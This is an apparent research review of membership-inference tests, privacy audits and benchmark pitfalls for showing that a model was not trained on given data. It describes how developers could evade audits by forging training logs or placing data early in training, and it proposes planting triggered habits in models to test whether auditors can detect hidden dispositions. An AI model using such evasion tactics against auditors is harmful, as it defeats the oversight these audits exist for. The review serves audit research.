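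An upper bound on ε has to come from a mathematical proof about the training procedure. Such a proof is useful for absence claims because it covers every record, including those the auditor would not think to test. It can still fail in practice because of mistakes that audits are good at catching. Xiang and colleagues mention supposedly private algorithms with errors in the analysis, and others that a badly chosen random seed or numerical rounding could undermine.

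Even a correct proof of differential privacy directly limits the effect of only one record. To limit the effect of k records, an auditor has to apply the definition k times, which turns the factor e^ε into e^(kε) when δ = 0. With ε = 0.1, one document can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most about 1.1, and a hundred documents by up to about 22,000. A developer could therefore train with strong differential privacy on a hundred hacking manuals and still end up with a model that has learned to hack. Developers of large models seldom offer even the single-record guarantee. According to *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026), providing it makes models noticeably worse and would require an expensive overhaul of existing data systems.

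### Auditing with one training run

Training a model hundreds of times to audit it is out of the question for anything large. Steinke and colleagues found a way to use a single run:

1. The auditor prepares a set of canaries and flips a fair coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. The developer trains the model once on the chosen canaries and the ordinary data.
3. The auditor computes a membership score for every canary, guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.
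4. The auditor counts how many guesses match the coin flips.

Before training, the odds that a given canary is in the data are even. If δ is zero, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, so each guess has at most an e^ε/(1 + e^ε) probability of being right. Steinke and colleagues proved that the auditor is then no more likely to reach any given number of right guesses than if the guesses were independent and each had this probability of being right. Other researchers had already tested many canaries on one model, but they had no proof that this was valid, which they needed because results from the same model are not independent.

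Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 85 right. If ε were 1, each guess would be right at most 73% of the time, and the chance of 85 or more correct guesses would be about 0.4%. The auditor can reject every value of ε up to about 1.25 at the 5% significance level. Steinke and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier with a proven upper bound of 4 on ε and obtained a lower bound of 1.8. They could see the model's weights throughout training, and the canaries reduced its accuracy by less than 5%.

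A gap like the one between 1.8 and 4 might mean that the proof is too pessimistic or that the audit is too weak. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2026) shows that one-run audits can be very weak even with the best possible guesses. It describes three simple algorithms whose ε is infinite, meaning they guarantee no privacy, but on which a one-run auditor does little better than chance.

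"Name and shame" picks one record at random and publishes it. The auditor can be sure about that record but knows nothing about the others, so over many guesses the success rate approaches 50%. "All or nothing" publishes the entire dataset with probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. If p is 1%, the average success rate is 50.5%. The last algorithm, XOR, takes a list of zeros and ones and reports only whether the number of ones is odd. Someone who knows every entry but one can work out the missing entry with certainty, and differential privacy is supposed to protect against such a person. But a one-run auditor, who randomizes all the entries at once, learns nothing about any single entry.

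Keinan and colleagues call this last problem interference, adapting the term from Xiang and colleagues. It arises whenever the effects of several canaries mix in the output, and Keinan and colleagues find it remains a large obstacle to auditing the most widely used private training method. Xiang and colleagues also find that the original one-run method gives loose bounds for the simplest case of adding bell-curve noise to a result. They get tighter bounds by modelling the whole trade-off between false alarms and misses instead of summarizing it in one ε.

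For absence claims, "name and shame" is probably the most worrying of the three, because a language model that reproduces one book word for word and retains nothing else from its training data would look quite private in a one-run audit with a thousand ordinary canaries.

One-run audits also need the developer's cooperation before training. Cebere and colleagues try to audit a finished model without it, using one set of texts known to be in the training data and another known not to be. They compare the earlier methods to randomized medical trials and their own to an observational study, since it has to account for other differences between the two sets, such as the texts' dates.

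Cebere and colleagues base their correction on a propensity score, the probability that a text is a member given only its own features. Suppose the publication date alone lets an auditor guess right 80% of the time. An analysis that assumed membership was decided by fair coin flips would estimate ε at ln 4, or about 1.4, even if the model had leaked nothing. With the correction, only success beyond 80% counts as leakage. They obtained useful bounds on GPT-2, a small language model, using machine-written texts as the non-members.

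The correction needs a good estimate of the propensity score and enough overlap between the two groups. It also measures how much a model leaks about its training data in general. An auditor with a disputed document does not know which group it belongs to and cannot determine this from a lower bound on ε.

### How many texts an audit needs

Even with a perfectly calibrated threshold, a test may have too little power for a negative result to mean much. The calculations below assume that members' and non-members' scores both follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, and that the means are d standard deviations apart. In that case

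AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The power on a single text at a false positive rate of 1% is 1 − Φ(2.33 − d).

For a pooled test with n texts in each group to detect real training 80% of the time at a one-sided false positive rate of 1%, the expected difference between the two averages must be 2.33 + 0.84 standard errors, so

n = 2(2.33 + 0.84)² / d².

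| AUC | d | Power on one text at 1% FPR | Texts needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 1.6% | about 640 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 5.7% | about 37 |

LiRA scored below 0.70 on ordinarily trained language models, and the tests that need little compute scored no higher than 0.55 on Pythia. An auditor who uses one of these simpler tests therefore needs a set of hundreds of texts that the developer either used in full or left out entirely.

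The formula for n also assumes that the scores are independent, which is seldom true of passages from one book or website. If the scores within each group have a correlation of 0.01, perhaps because of a shared style, and the two groups are independent of each other, the standard error of the difference cannot fall below √0.02, or 0.14 standard deviations, however many texts the auditor collects. At an AUC of 0.55, the expected difference is 0.18 standard deviations, so the power cannot exceed about 14%. A matching comparison set helps if it has the same shared features, because their effects cancel out in the difference.

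Testing documents one by one can fail to flag any of them even if the developer used them all. Suppose a developer used all twenty documents on an auditor's list, and the test has a power of 5%. If the test misses each document independently of the others, it flags none of them with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the misses tend to occur together, as they might with twenty similar pages of boilerplate, the probability can be as high as 95%.

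If the test flags no documents, that is some evidence that the developer did not use them. Suppose the test flags 5% of used documents and 1% of unused ones, and its errors are independent. It would flag none of twenty documents 82% of the time if the developer had used none of them, and 36% of the time if the developer had used them all. An auditor who initially thought these two cases equally likely would lower the probability that the developer had used the documents from 50% to 30%. To have a 95% chance of at least one correct flag, the auditor would need to test 59 documents that the developer had used.

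When members are rare, most of a test's flags can be wrong even if its false positive rate is low. Suppose an auditor screens a collection of 100 members and 10,000 non-members, using a test with a power of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%. On average, the test flags 10 members and 100 non-members, so only about 9% of the flags are correct. This calculation assumes that the stated error rates apply to this collection. It doesn't assume that errors on different documents are independent, although the actual counts will vary more if they are not.

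The 9,990 documents without a flag include 90 members. The lack of a flag lowers the chance that a given document is a member only from 0.99% to 0.90%, so the auditor learns almost nothing about that document.

### Different data, same model

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that different datasets can lead to the same weights, so an auditor can't count on avoiding statistics by examining a model's weights or a record of how training changed them.

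Models usually learn from small batches of examples. At each step, the training program works out how each example in the batch would change the weights, then applies the average change. Suppose a toy model has a single weight, w, predicts the same number every time, and learns by reducing its squared error. A batch affects w only through the average of its examples. The batches {1, 5} and {2, 4} have the same average, so they change w in the same way, and nobody could tell from w whether the training data had included a 5.

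In realistic models the match is usually only approximate, but larger batches make it closer. If a batch has b independent examples and the changes for single examples have total variance σ², then by Chebyshev's inequality the probability that the batch's average change is at least t away from its expected value is at most σ²/(bt²). Two large batches from the same source are therefore likely to have average changes close to the expected value, and so close to each other. Thudi and colleagues use this to prove that someone who can choose the batch size and keep drawing data from the same source can imitate an entire training run to within any positive margin of error, using completely different examples.

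A dishonest developer can exploit this to forge a training log. Suppose an auditor asks for a log that lists the weights and the batch at every step, and repeats the steps to check them. The developer can replace each batch that contained the disputed record with another that has nearly the same effect, and leave the logged weights unchanged. The log then appears to show that the developer never used the record. In a trial with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues found substitute batches of 1,000 images that produced weights within a distance of about 10⁻⁶ of the original step's weights. They concluded that auditors must check the training process itself, since neither the final weights nor a log of them can prove that a record was absent.

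A forged log gives the developer an answer to the accusation, but it does not make training without the record as likely as training with it. A membership test gives the same score whichever log the developer produces, because the weights are the same. If ordinary training without the record would rarely give such a score, the score remains evidence that the developer used the record.

Later work suggests the trick might not fool a careful auditor. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta et al., 2023) gives conditions under which no other batch could have produced the same step. These conditions are quick to check on a saved set of weights, and they held at every step sampled. But the conditions require an exact match, and even honest steps are not always exactly repeatable, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding.

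*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared the errors from forging with those from honest repetition. When a whole batch was replaced, the forging error was at least 10,000 times as large as the error from honest repetition at ordinary levels of numerical precision, and about 100 times as large with bfloat16, a less precise number format. An auditor who sets the tolerance at the level of honest error would easily catch these forgeries.

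Replacing a single example in a large batch is harder to catch. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, Suliman and colleagues found forging errors that were sometimes no larger than honest ones. The errors were smallest when the model already had a low loss on the example, because the example barely affected the weights. They also varied by several orders of magnitude over a run, and a developer who used a record many times has to hide every use.

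The auditor's tolerance is hard to set if the original hardware is not available. Suliman and colleagues could repeat a run exactly on the same type of processor with the right software settings, but on a different type the error rose to about 10⁻⁶. That is as large as Thudi and colleagues' forging error, so a tolerance wide enough to accept an honest run repeated on different hardware might also accept a forged one. The largest model in these experiments had 5.7 million parameters. Developers commonly train large language models with bfloat16 and very large batches, conditions that make forgery easier, so the reassuring results may not apply to those models.

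A stronger defence is to stop the developer from choosing the batches. In *zkUnlearner* (2025), a cryptographic procedure picks them at random in a way outsiders can check, and the developer proves each step was correct without revealing the data. This doesn't help if the dataset contains another example with nearly the same effect as the disputed example, because any batch with that example can replace a batch with the disputed one. The proposed remedy is to make the developer prove how similar the examples' effects are, and to treat close matches as suspicious.

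### Audits when neither side trusts the other

A developer may also have reasons to distrust the auditor. *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) considers a developer who has promised to delete some records and might do only part of the work. The auditor queries the model to check, and follows the agreed rules, but is also curious about which other records are still in the training data.

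They prove that, for a certain class of models, the auditor cannot do the job without learning something about those other records. Let α be the chance that the auditor passes a partial deletion and α′ the chance that the auditor fails a complete one. Let β be the auditor's advantage in telling whether a particular retained record is in the training data, where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty. Then

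β ≥ min(κ, 1) · (1 − α − α′) − r,

where r stands for correction terms that shrink as the training set grows. If both error rates are 5%, κ is 0.2 and r is negligible, the auditor gains an advantage of at least 0.18.

The number κ depends on how closely the retained record resembles the deleted ones in its effect on the model. If the retained record moved the weights along the same line as the deletion does, queries that reveal whether the deletion was complete will also reveal the record. An auditor could choose queries that avoid this, but only if they knew the retained records in advance.

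The theorem applies to convex models, such as logistic regression, whose training has a single best solution. It also assumes that the answers contain random noise and that the auditor chooses the queries without any particular retained record in mind. As the training set grows, the effect of deleting a fixed number of records and the correction terms both shrink, so the theorem alone is a poor guide to the size of the leak.

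In experiments on small logistic regression models, Tang and colleagues found that most retained records had little in common with the deleted ones and were barely exposed, but a few were much more exposed. For deletion requests covering up to a tenth of the data, κ was at least about 0.2 for the worst-affected record. They saw a similar but less tidy trade-off in neural networks trained on shopping records and on images.

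This drawback applies to audits that rely on querying the model; the theorem does not cover cryptographic checks of the training process. It also matters less if the retained data is public text than if it is medical records. A developer with medical records has a legitimate reason to limit the number of queries or add noise to the answers, but either restriction makes an incomplete deletion more likely to pass the audit.

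## Controlled training runs: how often the tests detect members

Researchers can measure a membership test's power by training their own models, though outsiders can't retrain a commercial model to measure it there. If researchers choose at random which texts go into the training data, they know whether each text is a member, and members differ from non-members only by chance.

### Texts seen once

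Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 language models on web text, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters each. For each experiment, they trained 128 reference models on random halves of a pool of up to 100 million texts, then used LiRA to test a target model trained in the same way. In the main experiment, each model was trained once on each of its texts, with about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently.

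| Parameters (millions) | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.592 |
| 85 | 0.699 |
| 140 | 0.683 |
| 302 | 0.689 |
| 489 | 0.547 |
| 604 | 0.654 |
| 1,018 | 0.553 |

Hayes and colleagues expected the test to have roughly the same power at every model size, because they increased the training data in proportion to the model. They have no firm explanation for the drop at 489 million parameters. When they instead trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, the test's power rose steadily with model size. An auditor therefore can't assume that a test will have the same power on a full-sized model as on a small imitation of it. Using more reference models would hardly have helped, since doubling them from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

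A newer experiment used a real developer's training recipe. The Allen Institute for AI releases its OLMo models with their training data, code and data order. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage of training, covering 50 billion tokens, for the one-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 1B. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document of each pair would replace a little of the original data. Their reference model was the institute's released version, which was a closer match than any real auditor would have because it was trained on the same data in the same order, apart from these replacements.

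Even so, the test could rarely identify a document that the model had seen once. On 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, the AUC was 0.767, but at a false positive rate of 1% the test caught only 3.8% of the members. If scores followed the bell curves assumed in the previous section, a test with that AUC would have caught about 10% of them.

Part of the shortfall probably comes from mixing documents from different sources. Training on some scientific papers made the model better at predicting all such papers. Papers it had never seen gained 0.042 nats per token in log-probability (a nat is about 1.4 bits), while being in the training data added only 0.023. Many unseen papers therefore rank near the top when all sources are ranked together and share a single threshold. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, power rose to 16.5%, and a refinement that standardizes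 the token scores raised it to 31.4%. They added both analyses after writing their protocol, so the higher figures are more tentative than the 3.8%.

Tests without a reference model stayed within 0.07 of an AUC of 0.5. (The best test in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that matches members to non-members without randomizing them, reached 0.68.)

The results for whole collections were much better. With 13 matched pairs, a pooled test had an 80% chance of detecting training on the collection at a false positive rate of 5%. An auditor would need 14 pairs if they retrained the model with the data in a different order, or 87 if they used the institute's published checkpoint from just before this stage. Audits of collections therefore look feasible for a model with an open recipe, provided the auditor has a matching unused document for each suspect one.

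### Repetition and timing

Membership tests score much higher when a model trains on the same text more than once. Hayes and colleagues trained a model with 44 million parameters on half of its usual data, but went through the data twice, so the total amount of training stayed the same. The AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. In another experiment, they trained a model with 140 million parameters repeatedly on about 524,000 texts. The AUC was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and it approached 1 after thirteen. With 7 million texts, ten passes raised it only to 0.797. Even when further passes raised the AUC, they sometimes reduced the tests' power at very low false positive rates, where an accuser would need it most.

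In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured how repetition affects detection in larger models. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each, they trained a second model on the same data plus book passages, biographies and exam questions, with each text inserted a randomly chosen number of times between 0 and 256. The texts inserted zero times served as non-members. The table gives the best AUC among four tests that need little compute (the loss threshold, zlib ratio, Min-K% and Min-K%++) for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

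| Copies | Passages from little-known books | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.571 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.620 | 0.686 | 0.731 |
| 16 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.943 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The same number of copies generally led to stronger memorization when the dataset was smaller, with 100 billion tokens of other text instead of 500 billion. Banaei and colleagues, with their much better reference model, needed fewer copies to detect members. They inserted some papers up to 32 times, and the effect on the model's predictions grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test began to detect most members at somewhere between four and eight copies.

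A negative result is therefore fairly good evidence that a developer did not train on dozens of copies of a text, but poor evidence that it did not train on a single copy. This makes audits more useful for famous novels, which people copy all over the web, than for a dangerous manual that someone posted once. Most web text seems to be more like the manual, with few copies. Hayes and colleagues' AUC hardly changed when they removed duplicates from their web data (0.680 against 0.683), although they removed only about 4% of the texts.

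Models also forget texts from early in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted their texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no sign of having memorized them. Inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them over the whole run. Banaei and colleagues tracked each document's effect through the run and found that, by the end of the stage, documents from roughly the first sixth retained at most 21% of their peak effect.

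Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive data early in training to reduce the risk that a model will reveal it. That seems like good advice for developers, but it also makes it harder for an auditor to tell that a developer used the data. A developer could therefore follow it to hide a dataset.

Most of the evidence survived the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Banaei and colleagues put both their models through the institute's full procedure, which includes training on examples of good answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. About 89% of the average effect on the inserted documents remained, along with 74% of the test's AUC advantage over guessing.

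Hayes and colleagues found that texts were easier to detect when they appeared late in training, were longer, or contained uncommon words. A short, plainly worded text from early in training is therefore among the hardest for an auditor to detect.

### Membership, recitation and skill

A member that the test detects easily may still be very hard to extract. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for one of their models, of which 713 were members. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. For the easiest member to extract, this was about one in 100,000, so someone would have to try about 230,000 times to have a 90% chance of generating those 50 tokens.

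This model was small and had seen each text once, so the result doesn't mean that large models never recite. Membership tests can, however, pick up weaker traces of training than recitation reveals. In one of Wei and colleagues' larger models, four copies of Wikipedia passages were enough to lower the loss measurably, while a difference in verbatim recitation appeared only at sixteen copies.

Membership is an even poorer guide to capability. Wei and colleagues found that training on some questions from an exam raised the model's score on those questions but mostly not on others from the same exam. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the model did worse on questions it had trained on in another format than on questions it had never seen.

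A model can also learn the content of a text without training on its wording. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of the biographies, and the models could often supply personal details when asked. At high repetition, the larger model, given only a name, did better than one trained on exact copies. An auditor who tested the original biographies would be testing documents that the developer could truthfully deny using, even though the model had learned the personal information in them.

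### Ranking records instead of judging them

An AUC describes a test's average behaviour over many texts, but the verdict on a single text can change if the developer retrains the model. Hayes and colleagues checked this for 16.8 million texts, using about 64 target models that had trained on each. The probability that LiRA gave to the correct answer averaged 0.543, slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and for a typical text it varied between models with a standard deviation of 0.143. LiRA would flag many members after one training run and clear them after the next, even though both runs had trained on them.

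*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* examines this instability and other ways earlier trials made the test look more effective than it is. Its models classify images and shopping records, so the exact figures don't carry over to language models. For each setting, 256 models were trained, and each was used in turn as the target.

One problem with the earlier trials was that the target models were badly overconfident on their training data. Developers can prevent this with standard methods known as regularization, such as randomly altering the training pictures or penalizing large weights. They can also start from a model already trained on a larger collection, which is called transfer learning. The table shows how these methods affected LiRA on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The intended false positive rate was 0.1%. Precision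 is the share of flagged pictures that were members.

| Training method | Model's accuracy | Power | Precision if 10% are members | Precision if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.6% | 10.2% | 92% | 51% |
| More regularization | 94.1% | 2.8% | 73% | 22% |
| Regularization and transfer learning | 97.0% | 0.6% | 37% | 5% |

The test became weaker as the models became more accurate. This is a problem for auditors, because a negative result is least informative for a model that generalizes well, and developers have good reason to build such models.

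Earlier trials had also set the threshold using the target model's own members and non-members, which an outside auditor does not have. Realistically, an auditor would have to set it on the reference models and hope that it also works on the target. On the regularized CIFAR-10 models, a threshold set this way to give a false positive rate of 0.001% gave 0.033% on average, and the rate varied widely from model to model. If 1% of the pictures were members, precision averaged 67%, whereas it had appeared to be 100% when the threshold was set on the target's own data.

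The paper then repeated the whole procedure twelve times with the same settings and different random seeds. At the strictest threshold, LiRA flagged 4,833 pictures in at least one run but only 367 in all twelve, an overlap of 7.6%. Yet when the paper ranked all 50,000 pictures by how detectable they were, the rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.83.

The ranking is steadier because small changes in a score usually move a picture only a few places, but they can reverse a verdict based on a strict threshold. About 90% of the pictures that dropped out of the top 1% in some run were still in the top 6%. Selecting by rank instead of by threshold gave the same stable core of about 368 pictures but roughly halved the number selected in at least one run, to 2,280. The very top of the ranking was still unstable, with only 134 pictures in the top 1% in every run.

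For absence claims, the ranking may be more useful than the verdicts. It measures how differently models behave with and without a record in their training data, so it shows which records the test has the power to detect. An auditor with a long list of suspect records could first rank them using reference models, then test the target on those near the top. A negative result on these records would be stronger evidence of absence than one on records that don't change a model's behavior when it trains on them.

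The paper also reports that, across 41 configurations, LiRA's power rose with the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data. For the three CIFAR-10 models in the table, the ratio was 71, 1.9 and 1.4. The ratio is easy to compute, and a developer could report it without revealing any data. A value close to 1 would suggest that a negative result from LiRA is almost no evidence that the model lacks the data.

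### The order of the training data

Forgetting makes old data hard to detect, but it also leaves a pattern that an auditor can test. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use it to tell whether one model derives from another. (A palimpsest is a manuscript on which traces of earlier writing remain visible under the new text.) Suppose a developer suspects that a rival's chatbot is a fine-tuned copy of their own model:

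1. The developer takes a large random sample of passages from their own training data and notes when in the run the model saw each one.
2. They obtain the probability that the rival's model gives to each passage.
3. They calculate the correlation between these probabilities and the training order.

If the developer shuffled the data before training, an independently trained model should not systematically assign higher probability to later passages. This gives an exact null distribution without retraining, as a randomly drawn marker does. The correlations between training order and probability are only about 0.001 to 0.1, but the developer can use up to a million passages. With a correlation of 0.01, about 310,000 passages are enough for a p-value of 10⁻⁸.

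Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models and obtained p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. The three Pythia derivatives with the weakest results had become much worse at predicting the original training data, so a rival who hides a model's origin in this way may end up with a worse model. A method that needs only the models' answers, without token probabilities, also worked.

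The test found what appears to be a mistake in the documentation of Pythia, a well-known model. Its developers describe one version with 2.8 billion parameters as trained on data without duplicates, but that version's predictions correlated with the order of the dataset with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. Researchers often use this model to study how training works, and nobody seems to have tried to deceive them.

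The same approach could refute a developer who denied building on someone else's model. But it can't show whether any single text was in the training data, because it relies on a faint trend across many thousands of passages. It also requires the order in which the original developer trained on its data, which companies seldom disclose. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a company could reveal the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

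### Canaries built to be found

If ordinary training text is too hard to detect, a developer can add text that is easier to detect. Developers have long inserted canaries, usually strings of random tokens, to measure how much their models memorize. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* that random canaries are a poor choice. A developer who finds that the model has not memorized them may conclude that it memorizes little, although other training text could be much easier to memorize.

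They fine-tuned ten models with up to 3 billion parameters on conversations in which people describe themselves, and added canaries made of an ordinary passage followed by a single secret token. They compared several ways of choosing the secret:

- a random token;
- one of the rarest tokens in the training data;
- a pair of tokens that seldom follow each other (this canary has two secret tokens);
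- the token that the model itself considers least likely;
- a new token, added to the model's vocabulary and used nowhere else.

The test used only a loss threshold, with no reference models. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, it detected 49.6% of canaries with new tokens at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 4.2% of those with random tokens. On Llama-3.2-1B, however, new tokens did worse than random ones (28% against 44%). Unlikely pairs did better than random tokens on all ten models.

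These figures depend on the usual way of fine-tuning, where the model learns only from the answer, which here is the secret. In pre-training, a model learns from every token, and the loss on the ordinary passage adds noise to the test. When Panda and colleagues trained the models on every token, the power on Qwen2.5-0.5B fell to 13.2% with new tokens and 0.8% with random ones. On the smallest GPT-2 model, the test did no better than guessing, even with new tokens.

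Better canaries also improve audits of differential privacy. For GPT-2 models fine-tuned with a proven upper bound of 4 on ε, the new tokens gave a lower bound of about 1 in the best cases, while random tokens gave a bound close to zero. These models were trained on each canary about 100 times. When models were trained on each canary only once, the audit detected no leakage.

Detectable canaries can support a claim that a model wasn't trained on the data containing them. Suppose that a test catches half of all canaries and 4% of ordinary documents, and that its misses are independent. If a developer trained on a file with twenty canaries, the test would have about a one-in-a-million chance of missing them all. It would have a 44% chance of missing twenty ordinary documents from the same file, so catching none of those would leave the question open. If the test catches no canaries, the developer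 almost certainly didn't train on the file as it stood, but could have filtered out the canaries before training.

But if a test detects half the canaries, an auditor can't assume that it would also detect half the newspaper articles in the training data, because Panda and colleagues designed the canaries to be as unlike ordinary text as possible. Failure on canaries is more informative, because a test that misses text designed to be conspicuous will probably also miss ordinary documents that the model saw equally often.

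To estimate how often a test detects an ordinary document that was in the training data, a developer would have to insert ordinary documents, as Banaei and colleagues did. These would have to match the disputed document in length, source, number of copies and position in the training run.

### A harmless habit as a positive control

Laboratories check a medical test by running it on a sample they know is infected, called a positive control. If the test misses the infection, nobody should trust its negative results on other samples. Canaries are positive controls for detecting training data. An audit of a disposition could similarly plant a harmless behaviour in a model and check whether its test detects it. This is an inference from the canary experiments, which measured the loss on inserted tokens and did not test planted behaviours.

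The procedure might go as follows:

1. The auditor invents 40 harmless habits, such as recommending walnuts whenever a user mentions a lighthouse, and writes training examples for each.
2. The developer picks 20 of them at random and adds their examples to the fine-tuning data of a copy of the model that it won't release.
3. Someone who knows which habits the developer picked checks that the copy really has them.
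4. A separate team, which doesn't know, looks for all 40 with the same tests that it uses to look for a harmful disposition.

If the team finds all 20 planted habits, its power to detect habits of this kind is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. If it finds none, its power is at most 14%, and its failure to find a harmful disposition is very weak evidence that the model lacks one. The team can estimate the false positive rate from the 20 habits left out. It could also compare its membership tests with its tests of behaviour to see how often a model trained on examples of a habit but did not pick it up.

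A planted habit is a useful control only to the extent that it resembles the disposition the auditor is worried about. A habit taught by a hundred explicit examples is a poor stand-in for a tendency that a model picks up from insecure code, where no example expresses the tendency. Preference data and reinforcement learning may leave different traces from either. Developers have also usually trained their models not to show harmful dispositions, so these may be harder to bring out than a harmless planted habit, such as a fondness for walnuts. The auditor could partly account for these differences by planting habits that appear only after a rare trigger, or by having the developer train against some of the planted habits afterwards.

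## Benchmarks assembled after training: false alarms and calibration

Controlled runs require researchers to choose the training data at random in advance. For a model that a company has already released, they have to assemble the members and non-members afterwards. They have usually done this by date, counting texts written before the model's training as members and later texts as non-members. Tests that barely beat guessing in controlled runs scored well on these benchmarks, and other researchers explained why within a year.

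### Old texts as members, new texts as non-members

The best-known benchmark of this kind is WikiMIA, which Shi and colleagues released with Min-K%. It contains 394 Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and 394 about events from 2023 or later. If a model was trained on Wikipedia between those dates, its training data almost certainly includes the old pages and cannot include the new ones, so the labels are reliable. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72 on WikiMIA across five models.

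The same team built BookMIA from 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorized and 50 books first published in 2023, with 100 excerpts from each. Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.88 on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Shi and colleagues then chose the threshold that best separated the two groups and applied it to 100 other copyrighted books. In nearly 90% of them, the test flagged more than half of the excerpts.

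GPT-3 may well have trained on those books, but this result is poor evidence for it. All the non-members used to set the threshold were from 2023, so nobody knew how often the test would flag an older book the model had never seen.

Doubts about WikiMIA appeared in early 2024. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They took members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set, which came from the same sources and period. Every AUC was below 0.6, except on computer code from GitHub. They suggested that the earlier high scores came from the gap in dates between members and non-members, since newer pages share fewer phrases with the training data. Maini and colleagues likewise concluded that Min-K% was detecting differences in time period rather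 than membership.

### Guessing without the model

If members and non-members differ in ways unrelated to training, a test that never queries the model should be able to tell them apart. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried such tests on eight published benchmarks. On WikiMIA, they first looked for dates in each passage and guessed "member" if the latest was before 2023. This caught 52.3% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. They then trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but not their order, on 80% of the passages and tested it on the rest. It caught 94.7% of members, compared with 43.2% for the best published membership test, which did query a model.

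If a blind classifier succeeds on the benchmark, a high score there is no evidence that the membership tests were picking up anything other than dates. The classifier's success doesn't prove that they were picking up dates, however.

This could badly mislead an auditor. Suppose a test responds only to the age of a text, so it flags 43% of old articles and 5% of new ones, whether or not the developer trained on them. On WikiMIA it would appear to have a power of 43% at a false positive rate of 5%. An auditor runs it on twenty new articles and gets one flag. Using the benchmark figures and assuming independent errors, the auditor calculates that if the developer had trained on all twenty, the test would produce at most one flag in only about one in 5,000 audits. It would actually do so 74% of the time. On twenty old articles, the test would produce about nine flags on average, even if the developer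 had trained on none of them.

Several other benchmarks were designed to be free of such differences. The table shows the share of members that Das and colleagues could still correctly guess at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Benchmark | What gave the members away | Best membership test | Blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers from any month up to a cutoff, against papers from the month after | Citing only older work | 5.9% | 10.6% |
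| Papers from the month before the cutoff, against papers from the month after | Slightly different technical vocabulary | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Books from 1850–1910, added to an online library before or after a cutoff | The format of the library's notes and links | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI, a set of pictures with captions | Characters that a translation program does not produce | 2.5% | 8.9% |

A one-month gap was enough to make the two sets of papers distinguishable. The cutoff in the second row was the end of February 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March. The March papers were about 25 times as likely as those from before the cutoff to contain either "GPT-4" or a formatting tag from a conference with a March deadline.

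LAION-MI failed in a less obvious way. Its makers had translated the non-members' captions into English and kept those that, on average, a classifier found hard to tell from the members' captions. But each of the telltale characters appeared in fewer than 1% of the members' captions and almost never in the non-members'. A benchmark can therefore look well matched on average and still be useless at low false positive rates, because a test can score well there by being right about only the few items it flags.

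Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) independently reached similar conclusions in *SoK*, a review of the field. Some of them had built the books benchmark in the table, and they acknowledged its problems. Even after they cut the first and last tenth of each book to remove the library's notes, a bag-of-words classifier had an AUC of 0.89. The distinguishing words included "mediæval" and racial slurs, both less common in the books that the library had added later. In BookMIA, they included contractions such as "didn't", which were formatted differently in the old and new books.

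According to the review, at least ten new membership tests had relied on benchmarks of this type. Meeus and colleagues ran five of them on a random split of the Pile, and none did significantly better than guessing. They also found that other researchers had used such benchmarks to judge whether models had forgotten data, which puts those conclusions in doubt too.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) still used an updated benchmark, WikiMIA-24, while noting that it probably has the same flaw as the original because only the dates had changed.

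### Clean splits

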